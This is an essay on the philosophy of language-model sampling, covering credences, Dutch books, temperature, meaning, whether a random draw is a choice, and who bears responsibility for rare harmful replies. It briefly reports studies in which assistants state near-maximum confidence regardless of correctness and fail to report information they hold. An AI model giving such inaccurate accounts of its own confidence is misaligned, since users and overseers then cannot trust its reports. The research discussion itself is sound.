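A network gives probabilities to tokens, while people believe propositions, such as that Fincher directed the film. Keeling and Street look for a rule that gets from one to the other. The simplest equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which in the example is 0.60. But this ignores other ways of saying yes. Adding these gives 0.76, but then the probabilities of yes and no don't add up to 1, because some tokens are neither. Dividing the total for yes by the combined total for yes and no gives

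0.76 / (0.76 + 0.14) = 0.84

This calculation leaves out "Probably", which expresses an attitude towards the proposition just as "Yes" does. Including it gives two scales of confidence, the probability of the word and the degree of confidence the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a 0.10 probability of "Probably" with a 0.60 probability of "Yes". Rewording the question, for example as "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", can also change the result.

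This difficulty means that token probabilities aren't literally credences, but they could still be good evidence of credences. Opinion poll results also change with the wording of the questions, and people still use them to find out what voters think.

### A bet that always loses

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that even a network with flawless probabilities will produce incoherent answers. Suppose candidates A and B are running in an election that only one of them can win. The network gives weight to three hypotheses about their chances.

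| Hypothesis | Weight | A wins | B wins | A or B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, since the last column is the sum of the two before it. Suppose a user asks about A, B, and "A or B" in three separate conversations, under greedy decoding. The most probable answer for A is 30%, with a weight of 0.4, and for B it is 40%. For "A or B", hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30%, so that is the most probable answer, with a weight of 0.6.

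If the model bets according to its answers, it will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A wins and $40 for one worth $100 if B wins. It will also sell, for $30, a ticket worth $100 if either wins. These trades leave it $40 down before the election. If A or B wins, it collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither wins, no more money changes hands, so it loses $40 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and many regard accepting one as a sign of irrational beliefs.

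The argument has two main premises. The first is that the network's probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that its answers to different questions reflect one consistent view of the propositions involved. The second is that the network is uncertain enough about the right figure that no single hypothesis has a weight above one half. Goldstein argues that training pushes networks towards both coherence and uncertainty, because people's writing is mostly consistent, so good predictions of it will be too, and because the penalties discourage extreme probabilities.

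A person with the same uncertainty would take a weighted average. For A this is 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 21%. For B it is 25%, and for "A or B" it is 46%, the sum of the two. A language model's answers also average to these figures over many samples at temperature 1. The incoherence comes from taking a single figure from the distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, even the averages are incoherent, at 22% for A, 27% for B and only 42% for "A or B". The incoherence is a good reason not to treat a single stated figure as the model's credence, but it is only a weak objection to the view that the credence is in the whole distribution at temperature 1.

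Goldstein discusses several ways to avoid this problem. If the three questions come up in one conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% and 40% are in its context, so it can answer 70%. Coherent beliefs might therefore belong to a conversation's thread even if they can't belong to the network. A network could also avoid the problem by breaking the semantic link between its answers, which would make its predictions somewhat less accurate, or by being certain of one figure.

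Certainty may be more plausible than Goldstein suggests. The post-training results above show that reinforcement learning pushes probabilities towards 1. If an assistant gives nearly all its probability to one figure for each question, greedy decoding and random draws will both return that figure. Coherence then depends only on whether the figures are consistent with one another. A reasoning model can also work out the weighted average in its private text before it answers. Neither possibility guarantees coherent answers, but both weaken the claim that the architecture rules them out.

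Goldstein accepts that people are sometimes incoherent too, but thinks we can explain their lapses as noise or bias acting on underlying beliefs, while a language model's answers just follow its token probabilities. But the token probabilities also need an explanation, and beliefs might be part of it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a system only predicts tokens from the fact that it was trained to predict them.

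Experiments can test how incoherent models are in practice. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether an observer could infer a single hidden degree of belief from some of a model's outputs and use it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. More capable models were generally more predictable, which is the opposite of what one would expect if incoherence were built in and pervasive.

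### Taking the model at its word

Perhaps a model believes whatever it asserts. Millière and Buckner describe a strong version due to the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who take people literally when they naturally say that a chatbot answered their question. They hold that answering a question makes sense only for something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that the chatbot answered should accept that it has them.

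Sampling is a problem for the view that every assertion expresses a belief. In the Fincher example, at temperature 1, the system answers yes in 76% of replies and no in 14%. On this view, the same network can believe in one conversation that Fincher directed the film and in another that he didn't, although it performed the same computation in both until the draw. A defender could say that each conversation has its own beliefs, but then the draw created the belief that the assertion is supposed to express, and the model as a whole has no single belief about the film.

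Greedy decoding prevents the contradiction between windows but allows others. If a network gives A and B a 40% chance each, and only one of them can be true, it gives "A or B" 80%. It will then answer no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B". Some philosophers think this can be reasonable in people too, because an assertion is often just a best guess. Someone who picks the favourite to win a ten-horse race may think it will probably lose. On this account, an assertion shows which answer the speaker ranks highest, even if the speaker is only 40% confident in it. Other philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, and Goldstein's network would break that rule.

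Still, a sampled assertion has effects like those of a belief. The forking-paths experiments showed that one wrong name can lead nearly every continuation to make the same mistake. Assistants' extra confidence in their own answers would strengthen this effect. When a chatbot claims to have thought of a number, often nothing in the system determines which number it is. An assertion about the world does constrain what the model says, but only from that point in the conversation onwards.

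### Do varying answers measure uncertainty?

A single answer may be due to chance, so researchers can sample many and look for a pattern. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 separate conversations, they may infer that it is about 95% confident. They can do this without access to the network's scores. In the yes-or-no example, 100 replies would give an estimate within about four percentage points of 0.76, provided that the researchers group the replies by meaning.

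Keeling and Street object that the pattern also depends on the sampler. At a temperature of 0.5 the same network outputs "yes" 94% of the time, and a severe top-p cut can make every reply identical. Herbold and Lemmerich write that choosing another temperature "effectively means that a different language model is used". Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 with no top-p cut, because these settings reproduce the probabilities the network learned in training. Anthropic's newest models allow almost no other settings. But Keeling and Street add that avoiding distortion is not enough, since nobody has explained why a model's credences should show up in the frequencies of its answers.

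Base models' sampled meanings have been found to be well calibrated, which suggests that variation among samples is a useful measure of their uncertainty, even without a full explanation. Variation is less useful for assistants, because after reinforcement learning a model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time. Foster's tests also showed that assistants often fail to vary their answers even when the prompt tells them to. A lack of variation is therefore weak evidence that an assistant is sure.

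Variation does not always show doubt either. A model asked to name any European capital might give twenty different answers, all of them correct. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't help, because Oslo and Rome differ in meaning. Shiller adds that even on factual questions, a network may be uncertain what the assistant in the script will say while assuming that the assistant knows the answer. Variation is most informative when a question has only one right answer and post-training has not sharpened the probabilities too much.

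### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for beliefs in the network's activity instead of its words. This is attractive because models' statements about their own confidence are often uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, nearly always give close to maximum confidence, whether or not they are right. It reviews other studies that found more informative signals inside such networks, and concludes that the models fail to report information they have.

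*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, a confidence score based on its token probabilities, and its internal activity just before it answered multiple-choice questions. This internal activity accounted for up to 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in the token-based score. The two confidence measures seem to be imperfect, partly independent readouts of a richer internal signal, which also influenced whether the model declined to answer.

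That signal guides behaviour, as a belief should, but it is poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Using the internal activity to pick the correct answer from a pair with one of each worked only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The token-based score did about as well, at 62%. So the model's decision to abstain depended on its confidence, and it had no hidden knowledge of when it was wrong.

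Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as a belief. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, the state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model says. Existing methods fall short. Probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had probably learned to detect something that often accompanies truth, such as similarity to a simple Wikipedia sentence. Keeling and Street add that even a state that tracks truth need not be a belief, since a probe could read the facts from a model's desires if the two happened to match.

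### What the temperature changes

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is something inside a system or a pattern in what the system does. Changing only the temperature can change what a language model writes, but it leaves the network's internal state the same at least until the first token is drawn. The two views can therefore differ on whether the change affects the model's beliefs.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), require both internal representations and stable dispositions to act for a mind. They find strong evidence for representations. One example is a small network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a view of the board. Probes could read from its activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. Later researchers altered this activity to "flip" a square, and the network's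 predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action, which they think depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. They look for representation mainly in the network and for action mainly in the chatbot that the sampler helps to create. On this view, changing the temperature can't change what the network represents when it reads a question, but it could change whether the chatbot behaves consistently enough to believe anything. A very high temperature might therefore remove a belief without replacing it.

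Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to avoid the question of what real belief requires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable method of interpretation, as that of something with the belief, whether or not the system also has a genuine belief. A programmer can ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux, and predict from the answer which commands it will use.

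Because quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour, the temperature can change them. If a network gives Paris a probability of 0.999 as the capital of France, the system will quasi-believe that Paris is the capital at any ordinary temperature. In the Fincher case, the system always says yes under greedy decoding, and plainly quasi-believes that Fincher directed the film. At temperature 1, it says yes in some conversations and no in others. Chalmers ties quasi-beliefs to the thread of a conversation, so each conversation might have its own, and the temperature would affect how many conversations have each quasi-belief. He thinks that current models have a large enough core of consistent behaviour to support many quasi-beliefs, and that they lack quasi-beliefs where their behaviour is too erratic.

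Keeling and Street take the opposite view of temperature. They argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean it literally, as a claim about a mental state that helps explain the model's behaviour. If such states exist, they are presumably encoded in the weights. Temperature is then an outside influence that distorts the evidence of a credence without changing the credence itself, much as a drink might change what someone says about a colleague but not their opinion. They consider it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive and warn that all the standard measurements could be wrong even if credences exist.

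This contrast is less sharp in a long reply. A higher temperature may lead the sampler to draw "No", and the network then processes a text in which the assistant has denied that Fincher made the film. This changes the network's later internal activity and might change what a probe reads from it. On a view that locates beliefs in that activity, the temperature can indirectly change what the model believes three sentences later, though not what it believes when it finishes reading the question.

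### Words without meaning

All of these views assume that the words mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meanings only because of speakers' intentions, and that language models lack the right kind of intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's simplest example is "A bat is stuck in the window." If a speaker called Sita says this because she thinks she sees a flying mammal, then she has said something about an animal, even if the object is a piece of sports equipment and everyone else thinks she means that. Her intention determines what she said, and nothing would determine it if she had no intention. They extend the argument from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could mean something else in another language, and speakers' intentions determine which language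 they are using.

One reply is that a model can borrow its meanings from the people who wrote its training text. Someone who overhears Sita and repeats her sentence can report what she said without knowing which kind of bat she meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that such borrowing happens but think it is rare, and in this case it still depends on Sita's intention. A language model's training text comes from many people who used "bat" in both senses, so it is hard to say whose intention would give a newly sampled "bat" its meaning.

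If they are right, a sampled sentence can't express a belief at any temperature. Adding up the probabilities of "Yes" and "Absolutely" wouldn't measure confidence in a proposition either, because the two words would be equivalent only to human readers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people could still learn from the output.

The claim that models lack the necessary intentions is the weaker half of the argument. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support it partly by arguing that models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. The Othello network learned only from lists of moves, yet its activity carried detailed information about the board. But a network can carry information about a board without intending to refer to it. The experiments in which Claude models disowned inserted words suggest that a network can keep track of which word it was about to produce,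 but they don't test whether it meant anything by that word.

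## Whether the draw is a decision

Some language models can run software. If the sampler draws "delete" where it might have drawn "keep", the software deletes a file. We would normally ask who decided to delete it and why, and the random number used in the draw doesn't seem to answer either question.

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a language model that samples its outputs makes no choices in the sense that matters for praise and blame. The argument starts from the premise that moral responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". We blame someone who deliberately deceives a friend, but not someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure, because the lie expresses a commitment, however bad, and we can ask the liar to defend it or take it back.

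Keshet then claims that this kind of agency requires intrinsic intentionality, which means that a thought is about something for the thinker and not only for an observer. A person who thinks there is a dog in a yard is mistaken if there isn't one. A thermometer that wrongly reads 22°C is faulty but not mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only to the people who interpret it that way. Commitment-bearing agency also requires self-attribution. Someone who makes a promise understands the promised action as their own and can recognise whether they have kept their word.

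The next premise is that this agency is the free will that matters for responsibility. For Keshet, free will is acting for reasons and owning the result, and it doesn't depend on chance. The remaining premise is that language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor self-attribution. It follows that they are not proper subjects of praise or blame, although people can still judge their outputs right or wrong.

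### What the argument establishes

Keshet writes that randomness "introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". This is right, and it follows from the account of free will. If being free means acting for reasons, adding a random number can't make a system free, and removing it can't make the system less free. A model would be as responsible under greedy decoding as at temperature 1, if it is responsible at all. And a system that did act for reasons would not lose its agency because a random number settled some of the details. So the conclusion depends on the claim about the network, and the point about sampling adds little.

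*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) defends nearly the opposite conclusion, using models at temperature zero, where there is no random draw to mistake for a choice. Porter uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of free will, on which a deterministic system can be free if it weighs reasons, keeps to its values and adjusts when it learns something new. Porter gave models moral dilemmas, added complications such as a personal relationship or social pressure, and reports that they revised their decisions in response. This test is too easy to pass, because the hypothesis would have failed only if the decisions had stayed the same. A model that gave way to every objection, good or bad, would have passed. Keshet and Porter agree that free will doesn't need chance, but disagree about whether the network responds to reasons.

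Keshet's evidence that it doesn't comes largely from how developers build and train it. The network turns tokens into probabilities, it learns words only through their relations to other words, and its training rewards good predictions whether or not they are true. This describes a base model fairly well. Keshet adds that sampling "is not used during training and is applied only at inference", the stage when a trained model answers questions. That is also true of a base model. But reinforcement learning uses answers that the sampler drew, and often rewards the correct ones, so the quoted claim is false of today's assistants, including the reasoning models that Keshet explicitly covers.

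This correction means that an assistant's probabilities partly reflect what happened when it acted on earlier draws, much as a person's habits reflect how earlier actions turned out. It doesn't refute Keshet, though, because a thermostat that adjusted itself after every error still wouldn't own its readings.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the description. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals, yet people still weigh reasons. Concluding that a network only does statistics because developers trained it on a statistical task is the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. Keshet also says that models have no standpoint from which to endorse or disavow their outputs. The experiments in which Claude models disowned inserted words are some evidence against this, though checking a word against one's own predictions involves much less than standing by a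 promise.

Keshet's appendix replies to four objections. One draws on Dennett, who held that if we can usefully predict a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires, that may be enough to count it as an agent. Keshet answers that such predictions show how people model the system, not whether it has beliefs and desires. Another comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a computer with the right organisation would have mental states too. Keshet answers that matching inputs to outputs doesn't make a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also require the right internal organisation. Keshet further claims that no organisation is enough without intrinsic meaning, and that claim assumes what functionalists deny.

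Compatibilists think that an action can be free even though earlier events caused it, as long as the causes include the right kind of response to reasons. Keshet accepts this but says that models respond to statistical correlations rather than reasons. The other objection is that models write sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justify breaking them in another, and be unable to reconcile the two. This is a serious problem for anyone who attributes commitments to the network as a whole, but less so for someone who attributes them to a single conversation, where the model's earlier words are still part of its input.

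### Picking and choosing

People settle many things without a reason, and we don't usually say that they have failed to act. Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* describes a distinction that the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in 1977. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they take one of several options they are indifferent between. A shopper may choose tomato soup over chicken soup and then pick one of several identical cans. Sunstein thinks that people pick often, that picking is easier than choosing, and that it sometimes makes sense for government officials to pick.

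Drawing between tokens with nearly equal probabilities can look like picking, as when the question is Feynman's birthplace and both "Queens" and "New York City" are right. But equal probabilities don't always mean that the options are equally good. If a medical assistant gives "benign" and "malignant" a probability of 50% each, a draw between them isn't picking, because there is a reason to prefer one answer that the probabilities don't reflect.

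Suppose the network gives "keep" 90% and "delete" 10%, and these figures reflect how strongly the text supports keeping the file. If the sampler draws "delete", the outcome may be neither a choice nor a pick, since it goes against the preference and picking requires having no preference. In ten such draws, the chance of at least one "delete" is 65%.

But if the split is between "Yes" and "Absolutely", the draw affects only the wording. In his 1978 chapter *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*, Dennett imagines a person answering easy questions on a machine with yes and no buttons and yes and no foot pedals. Once a minute, a radioactive source determines whether the person uses the buttons or the pedals. No physicist could predict which limb will move, but anyone can predict the answer to "Do fish swim?" Chance can affect how someone carries out an action without affecting what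 they do.

Suppose that one reply in 10,000 recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Because the other 9,999 are safe, the harmful reply is even harder to describe as the network's choice. But doctors who are firmly against harming their patients don't deliberately prescribe a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 appointments. If the network's preference for safe advice were like theirs, it would not produce dangerous advice at a small, steady rate. Whether the system decided to give the dangerous advice depends on what we count as the decision.

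### The distribution as the decision

Perhaps the network decides on the odds, and the draw only carries out that decision. Game theorists call a plan that gives each action a probability a mixed strategy. The best plan in the patrol task was a mixed strategy that gave each of the four servers a 25% chance of inspection. Someone who adopts that plan and draws lots for each inspection can't reveal the next one in advance, because they don't know it. They decided to use those odds, not to inspect server C in the fourth round.

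The network is in a similar position, because it finishes computing the odds before the sampler settles on a word. But game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy is. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, set out several readings and criticise most of them. One of their examples is a soldier on guard who may fall asleep and an officer who may inspect. If the guard is awake, the officer gets 3 points for staying away and 2 for inspecting. If the guard is asleep, the officer gets 0 for staying away and 1 for inspecting. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing plans alone. The guard then sleeps with the probability s that makes the officer's two options equally good:

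3(1 − s) = 2(1 − s) + s

This gives s = 1/2. A harsher punishment for sleeping doesn't change s but lets the officer inspect less often. Raising the officer's reward for catching a sleeping guard from 1 to 9 reduces s to 1/10.

This is odd if the probabilities are the guard's own decision, because they depend on the officer's rewards and not on the guard's. At equilibrium, the guard would do equally well by sleeping, staying awake or mixing the two in any proportion, and so has no reason to prefer 1/2 to 1/3. Osborne and Rubinstein add that people who randomise on purpose usually want to influence someone else. Tax authorities, for example, audit at random, want taxpayers to know it, and care about the odds.

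Some theorists therefore treat the probabilities as other people's beliefs. Each guard sleeps or stays awake without randomizing, and the 1/2 describes the officer's uncertainty. But the theory then predicts very little, since it allows the guard any action that is best given the shared beliefs. The probabilities could also be frequencies in a large population of guards, half of whom sleep. Osborne and Rubinstein note that this reading works even for animals and flowers, which presumably don't make decisions.

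Alternatively, each action may depend on something that the theory leaves out, such as the player's mood or breakfast. Osborne and Rubinstein find it hard to accept that deliberate behaviour depends on irrelevant factors. In 1973, the economist John Harsanyi proposed a version that avoids this difficulty by giving each player a slight private inclination towards one action. Everyone then acts on a preference and only looks random from outside.

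All of these readings have counterparts in a language model. A user who doesn't know the seed is as uncertain as the officer. The conversations a service handles in a day form a population. The random number resembles the breakfast, since it affects the answer without being a reason for it. The distribution is a decision only if the network in some sense chooses the odds. This fits current assistants poorly, since they often fail to produce the right odds even when their instructions state them.

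#### Reading moral choices before the draw

Researchers sometimes treat the distribution as the choice anyway, because it is convenient to measure. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, did this to test whether models weigh moral values consistently. Suppose a model judges that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tank, that destroying the tank is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making the civilians watch. These judgements form a circle, so no ranking could have produced them. A ranking must be transitive, which means that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.

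The team showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and told them to answer "1" or "2" for the worse one. Each sentence described a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being, which made 21 pairs of principles. The team used six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders, so each model had 12 sets of 21 choices. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" from the first token of the answer, so they did not need to repeat any question. They then checked each set against three standards.

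| Standard | What it requires | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak utility | One ranking that every pair follows with a probability of at least 50% | 36 |
| High certainty | One ranking that every pair follows with a probability of at least 90% | 8 |
| General random utility | A mixture of rankings that reproduces all the probabilities | 13 |

The random utility standard generalises Thurstone's idea that a person's values fluctuate. Suppose a model prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No single ranking fits these figures, but the model could produce them by using the ranking A-B-C on 40% of occasions and B-C-A, C-A-B and C-B-A on 20% each. If instead the model always prefers A to B and B to C, every ranking in the mixture must put A above C, so a model that preferred A to C only half the time would fail the standard.

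GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the weak standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the high-certainty standard in 6. Swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the way it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, it moved physical harm from Grok's worst violation to its second least bad. When the team averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, the average ranking matched none of the individual sets, even though four of the five models then seemed to share a neat moral ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

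Meeting the weak standard in 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. If a coin flip decided each of the 21 pairs, the ranking would be consistent only about once in 416 attempts (7!/2^21). The models' probabilities therefore contain a good deal of order, but where a description appears on the page easily disturbs it.

How decisive a model looks also depends on the sampler. Wasson and colleagues used probabilities at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 75% preference becomes a 90% preference and meets the high-certainty standard. Under greedy decoding, all 36 sets with a consistent ranking would meet all three standards, barring exact ties, because the model would always follow its ranking. So we can't tell from the network's scores alone whether the system applies a ranking firmly or only leans towards it.

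Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that treating a first-token probability as a preference is an assumption. Their method also required switching off reasoning, which might have changed the answers, and leaving out Claude, because Anthropic doesn't provide the probabilities.

### The drawn word as the decision

If a network gives the word "delete" a 10% probability, the file is removed only when the sampler draws that word. Every later forward pass then starts from a text in which the system has given the command. This is a good reason to identify the decision with the draw, especially for people who have to live with the consequences. But on that view, the same network, given the same text, decides to keep the file in one run and to delete it in another, and nothing in the network explains the difference.

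Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that testers get a false picture of a system if they look at a single greedy output. In theory they side with the distribution, which they regard as what matters for "artificial cognition". Their safety argument, however, counts drawn replies, and one harmful reply is enough for a failure. If each draw has a probability q of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in k independent draws is

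1 − (1 − q)^k

When q is 1%, 16 draws include at least one harmful reply about 15% of the time. If the greedy reply to the same prompt is safe, a greedy test shows no risk. Joshi and colleagues call this "concealed risk" and distinguish such prompts from those that are safe under both methods and those that fail even under greedy decoding.

Testing a model with greedy decoding can also understate what it can do. Suppose a model classifies a review correctly in 60% of draws, using three equally likely wordings that start with different tokens. In the other 40%, it gives the wrong answer, always in the same words. Greedy decoding gives the wrong answer every time, because that wording has a probability of 40% and each correct wording has only 20%. A majority vote over nine draws would be right 73% of the time.

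Joshi and colleagues looked for this effect in BESSTIE, a collection of reviews and Reddit comments in Australian, Indian and British English, which models classified by sentiment or sarcasm. They report that most models scored 8 to 22 percentage points lower under greedy decoding than with a majority vote over 16 draws. These figures need caution because, according to the captions, two other tables in the paper contain simulated values and one graph of the BESSTIE results is a placeholder. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of randomness, since the vote uses 16 answers and greedy decoding uses one.

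The formula holds regardless of those results, but greedy decoding can overstate or understate the risk. If 60% of draws are harmful and the greedy reply is too, a greedy test would give a risk of 100%. For very rare outputs, a handful of draws is hardly better than one greedy reply. If one reply in 10,000 is harmful, even 32 draws, the largest number in Joshi and colleagues' safety design, would include a harmful reply only 0.3% of the time. A tester would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

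### Draws that propose and passes that judge

A decision could also span more than one token. In his chapter, Dennett looked for a role for chance in human decisions that would satisfy libertarians, the philosophers who think that people have free will and that it is incompatible with determinism. He ruled out a role at the end of the process, because once someone has worked out the best course of action, it would be "insane" to hope for chance to "flip the coin before action".

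Dennett put chance at the beginning of deliberation instead. In his model, considerations come to mind partly at random, and the person then discards some, weighs the others and acts. His example is Jones, a doctoral student who has a week to choose between jobs at Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of six considerations, which on balance favour Swarthmore, so she accepts that job. Then she thinks of a seventh that would have led her to choose Chicago. Nobody could have predicted her choice without knowing what would come to mind, but she would have had a sensible rationale either way.

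Dennett thought that this model helped explain why people feel they author their decisions, since, like inventors, they select from what chance turns up. It also gives moral education a role, because upbringing can make some considerations more likely to occur without guaranteeing that they will. Training has a similar effect on a network's probabilities. Dennett then conceded that the chance need not be genuine. A computer's random number generator would do just as well, because his model only requires considerations to turn up without a pattern. So it doesn't matter here that the sampler's numbers come from a seed.

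When a language model produces a single token, it reverses Dennett's order, because the network evaluates the options before the sampler picks one at random. Over a longer text, a random draw can come first and evaluation can follow, as Dennett proposed. If a reasoning model were advising Jones, one draw might bring up the teaching load, and later forward passes could dismiss it or build on it. By the time the model names a university, its reasoning may have given one name nearly all the probability, so the final draw is unlikely to change the answer.

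This works only if later passes can reject what the sampler drew. In the forking-paths text about the actress, for example, hardly any continuation corrected the wrong name. A model that answers first and explains afterwards may also produce a plausible rationale for whichever answer the sampler drew. Researchers could test for real selection by inserting good and bad considerations into a model's reasoning and checking whether only the good ones influence the answer.

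Keshet argues that systems that generate several lines of reasoning and select among them do not deliberate, because they usually select by likelihood, consistency or an outside score, and not by recognising reasons as reasons. That is a fair description of majority voting, where an ordinary program counts the answers. But when the network itself compares the options in its written reasoning, Keshet is assuming the point in dispute, that the comparison isn't a response to reasons.

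### Who answers for a rare bad draw

Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems, but doesn't divide it among them. One way to divide it is by who controls each part of the risk. The 1-in-10,000 reply that recommends a dangerous dose might depend on a single very unlikely word, or on four words in a row that each have a probability of 1 in 10. The table assumes only two options at each of these steps.

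| Setting | One very unlikely word | Four fairly unlikely words |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 45 million |
| Temperature 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Temperature 2 | 1 in 101 | 1 in 256 |
| Temperature 1, top-p cut at 0.99 | Never | 1 in 10,000 |

The developer trained the network and so is responsible for the odds at temperature 1, whether or not a network can be responsible for anything itself. Whoever sets the temperature can change those odds, and raising it from 1 to 2 makes the dangerous reply about 40 to 100 times as likely. A top-p cutoff prevents that reply if it depends on one very unlikely word, but not if the system reaches it through several ordinary-looking steps. Customers can't change the temperature of Anthropic's newest models, so Anthropic is responsible for that setting. Someone who runs an open-weight model sets the temperature and is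 responsible for it.

The deployer, the company that offers the system to the public, controls how many draws it makes and what each one can do. A user who asks about the medicine once has a 0.01% chance of getting the dangerous reply. A company that answers the question a million times should expect to give the dangerous reply about 100 times. Although each user who gets that reply is unlucky, the company can foresee how often it will happen. The company can also check replies before it sends them or require a person's approval before a command deletes a file.

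Leaving a matter to chance doesn't generally relieve people of responsibility for it. Hospital administrators may allocate kidneys by lottery, and blaming them for which patients lose would be unfair. But if they enter a patient whom the operation is likely to kill, they are at fault even if someone else wins. Picking is harmless when every option is acceptable, and the people who set up the lottery are responsible for making sure of that. By this standard, two companies with the same model, settings and safeguards are equally at fault, even if only one has had a bad draw and must compensate a victim.

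Users can be responsible too, for example when they deliberately look for the dangerous version. Someone who regenerates the reply 10,000 times has a 63% chance of finding it.

After an incident, investigators can check whether the draw was rare by running the same prompt many times with the same settings and new random numbers. If the dangerous reply appears in 10 of 100 runs, it is hard to blame the incident on bad luck.
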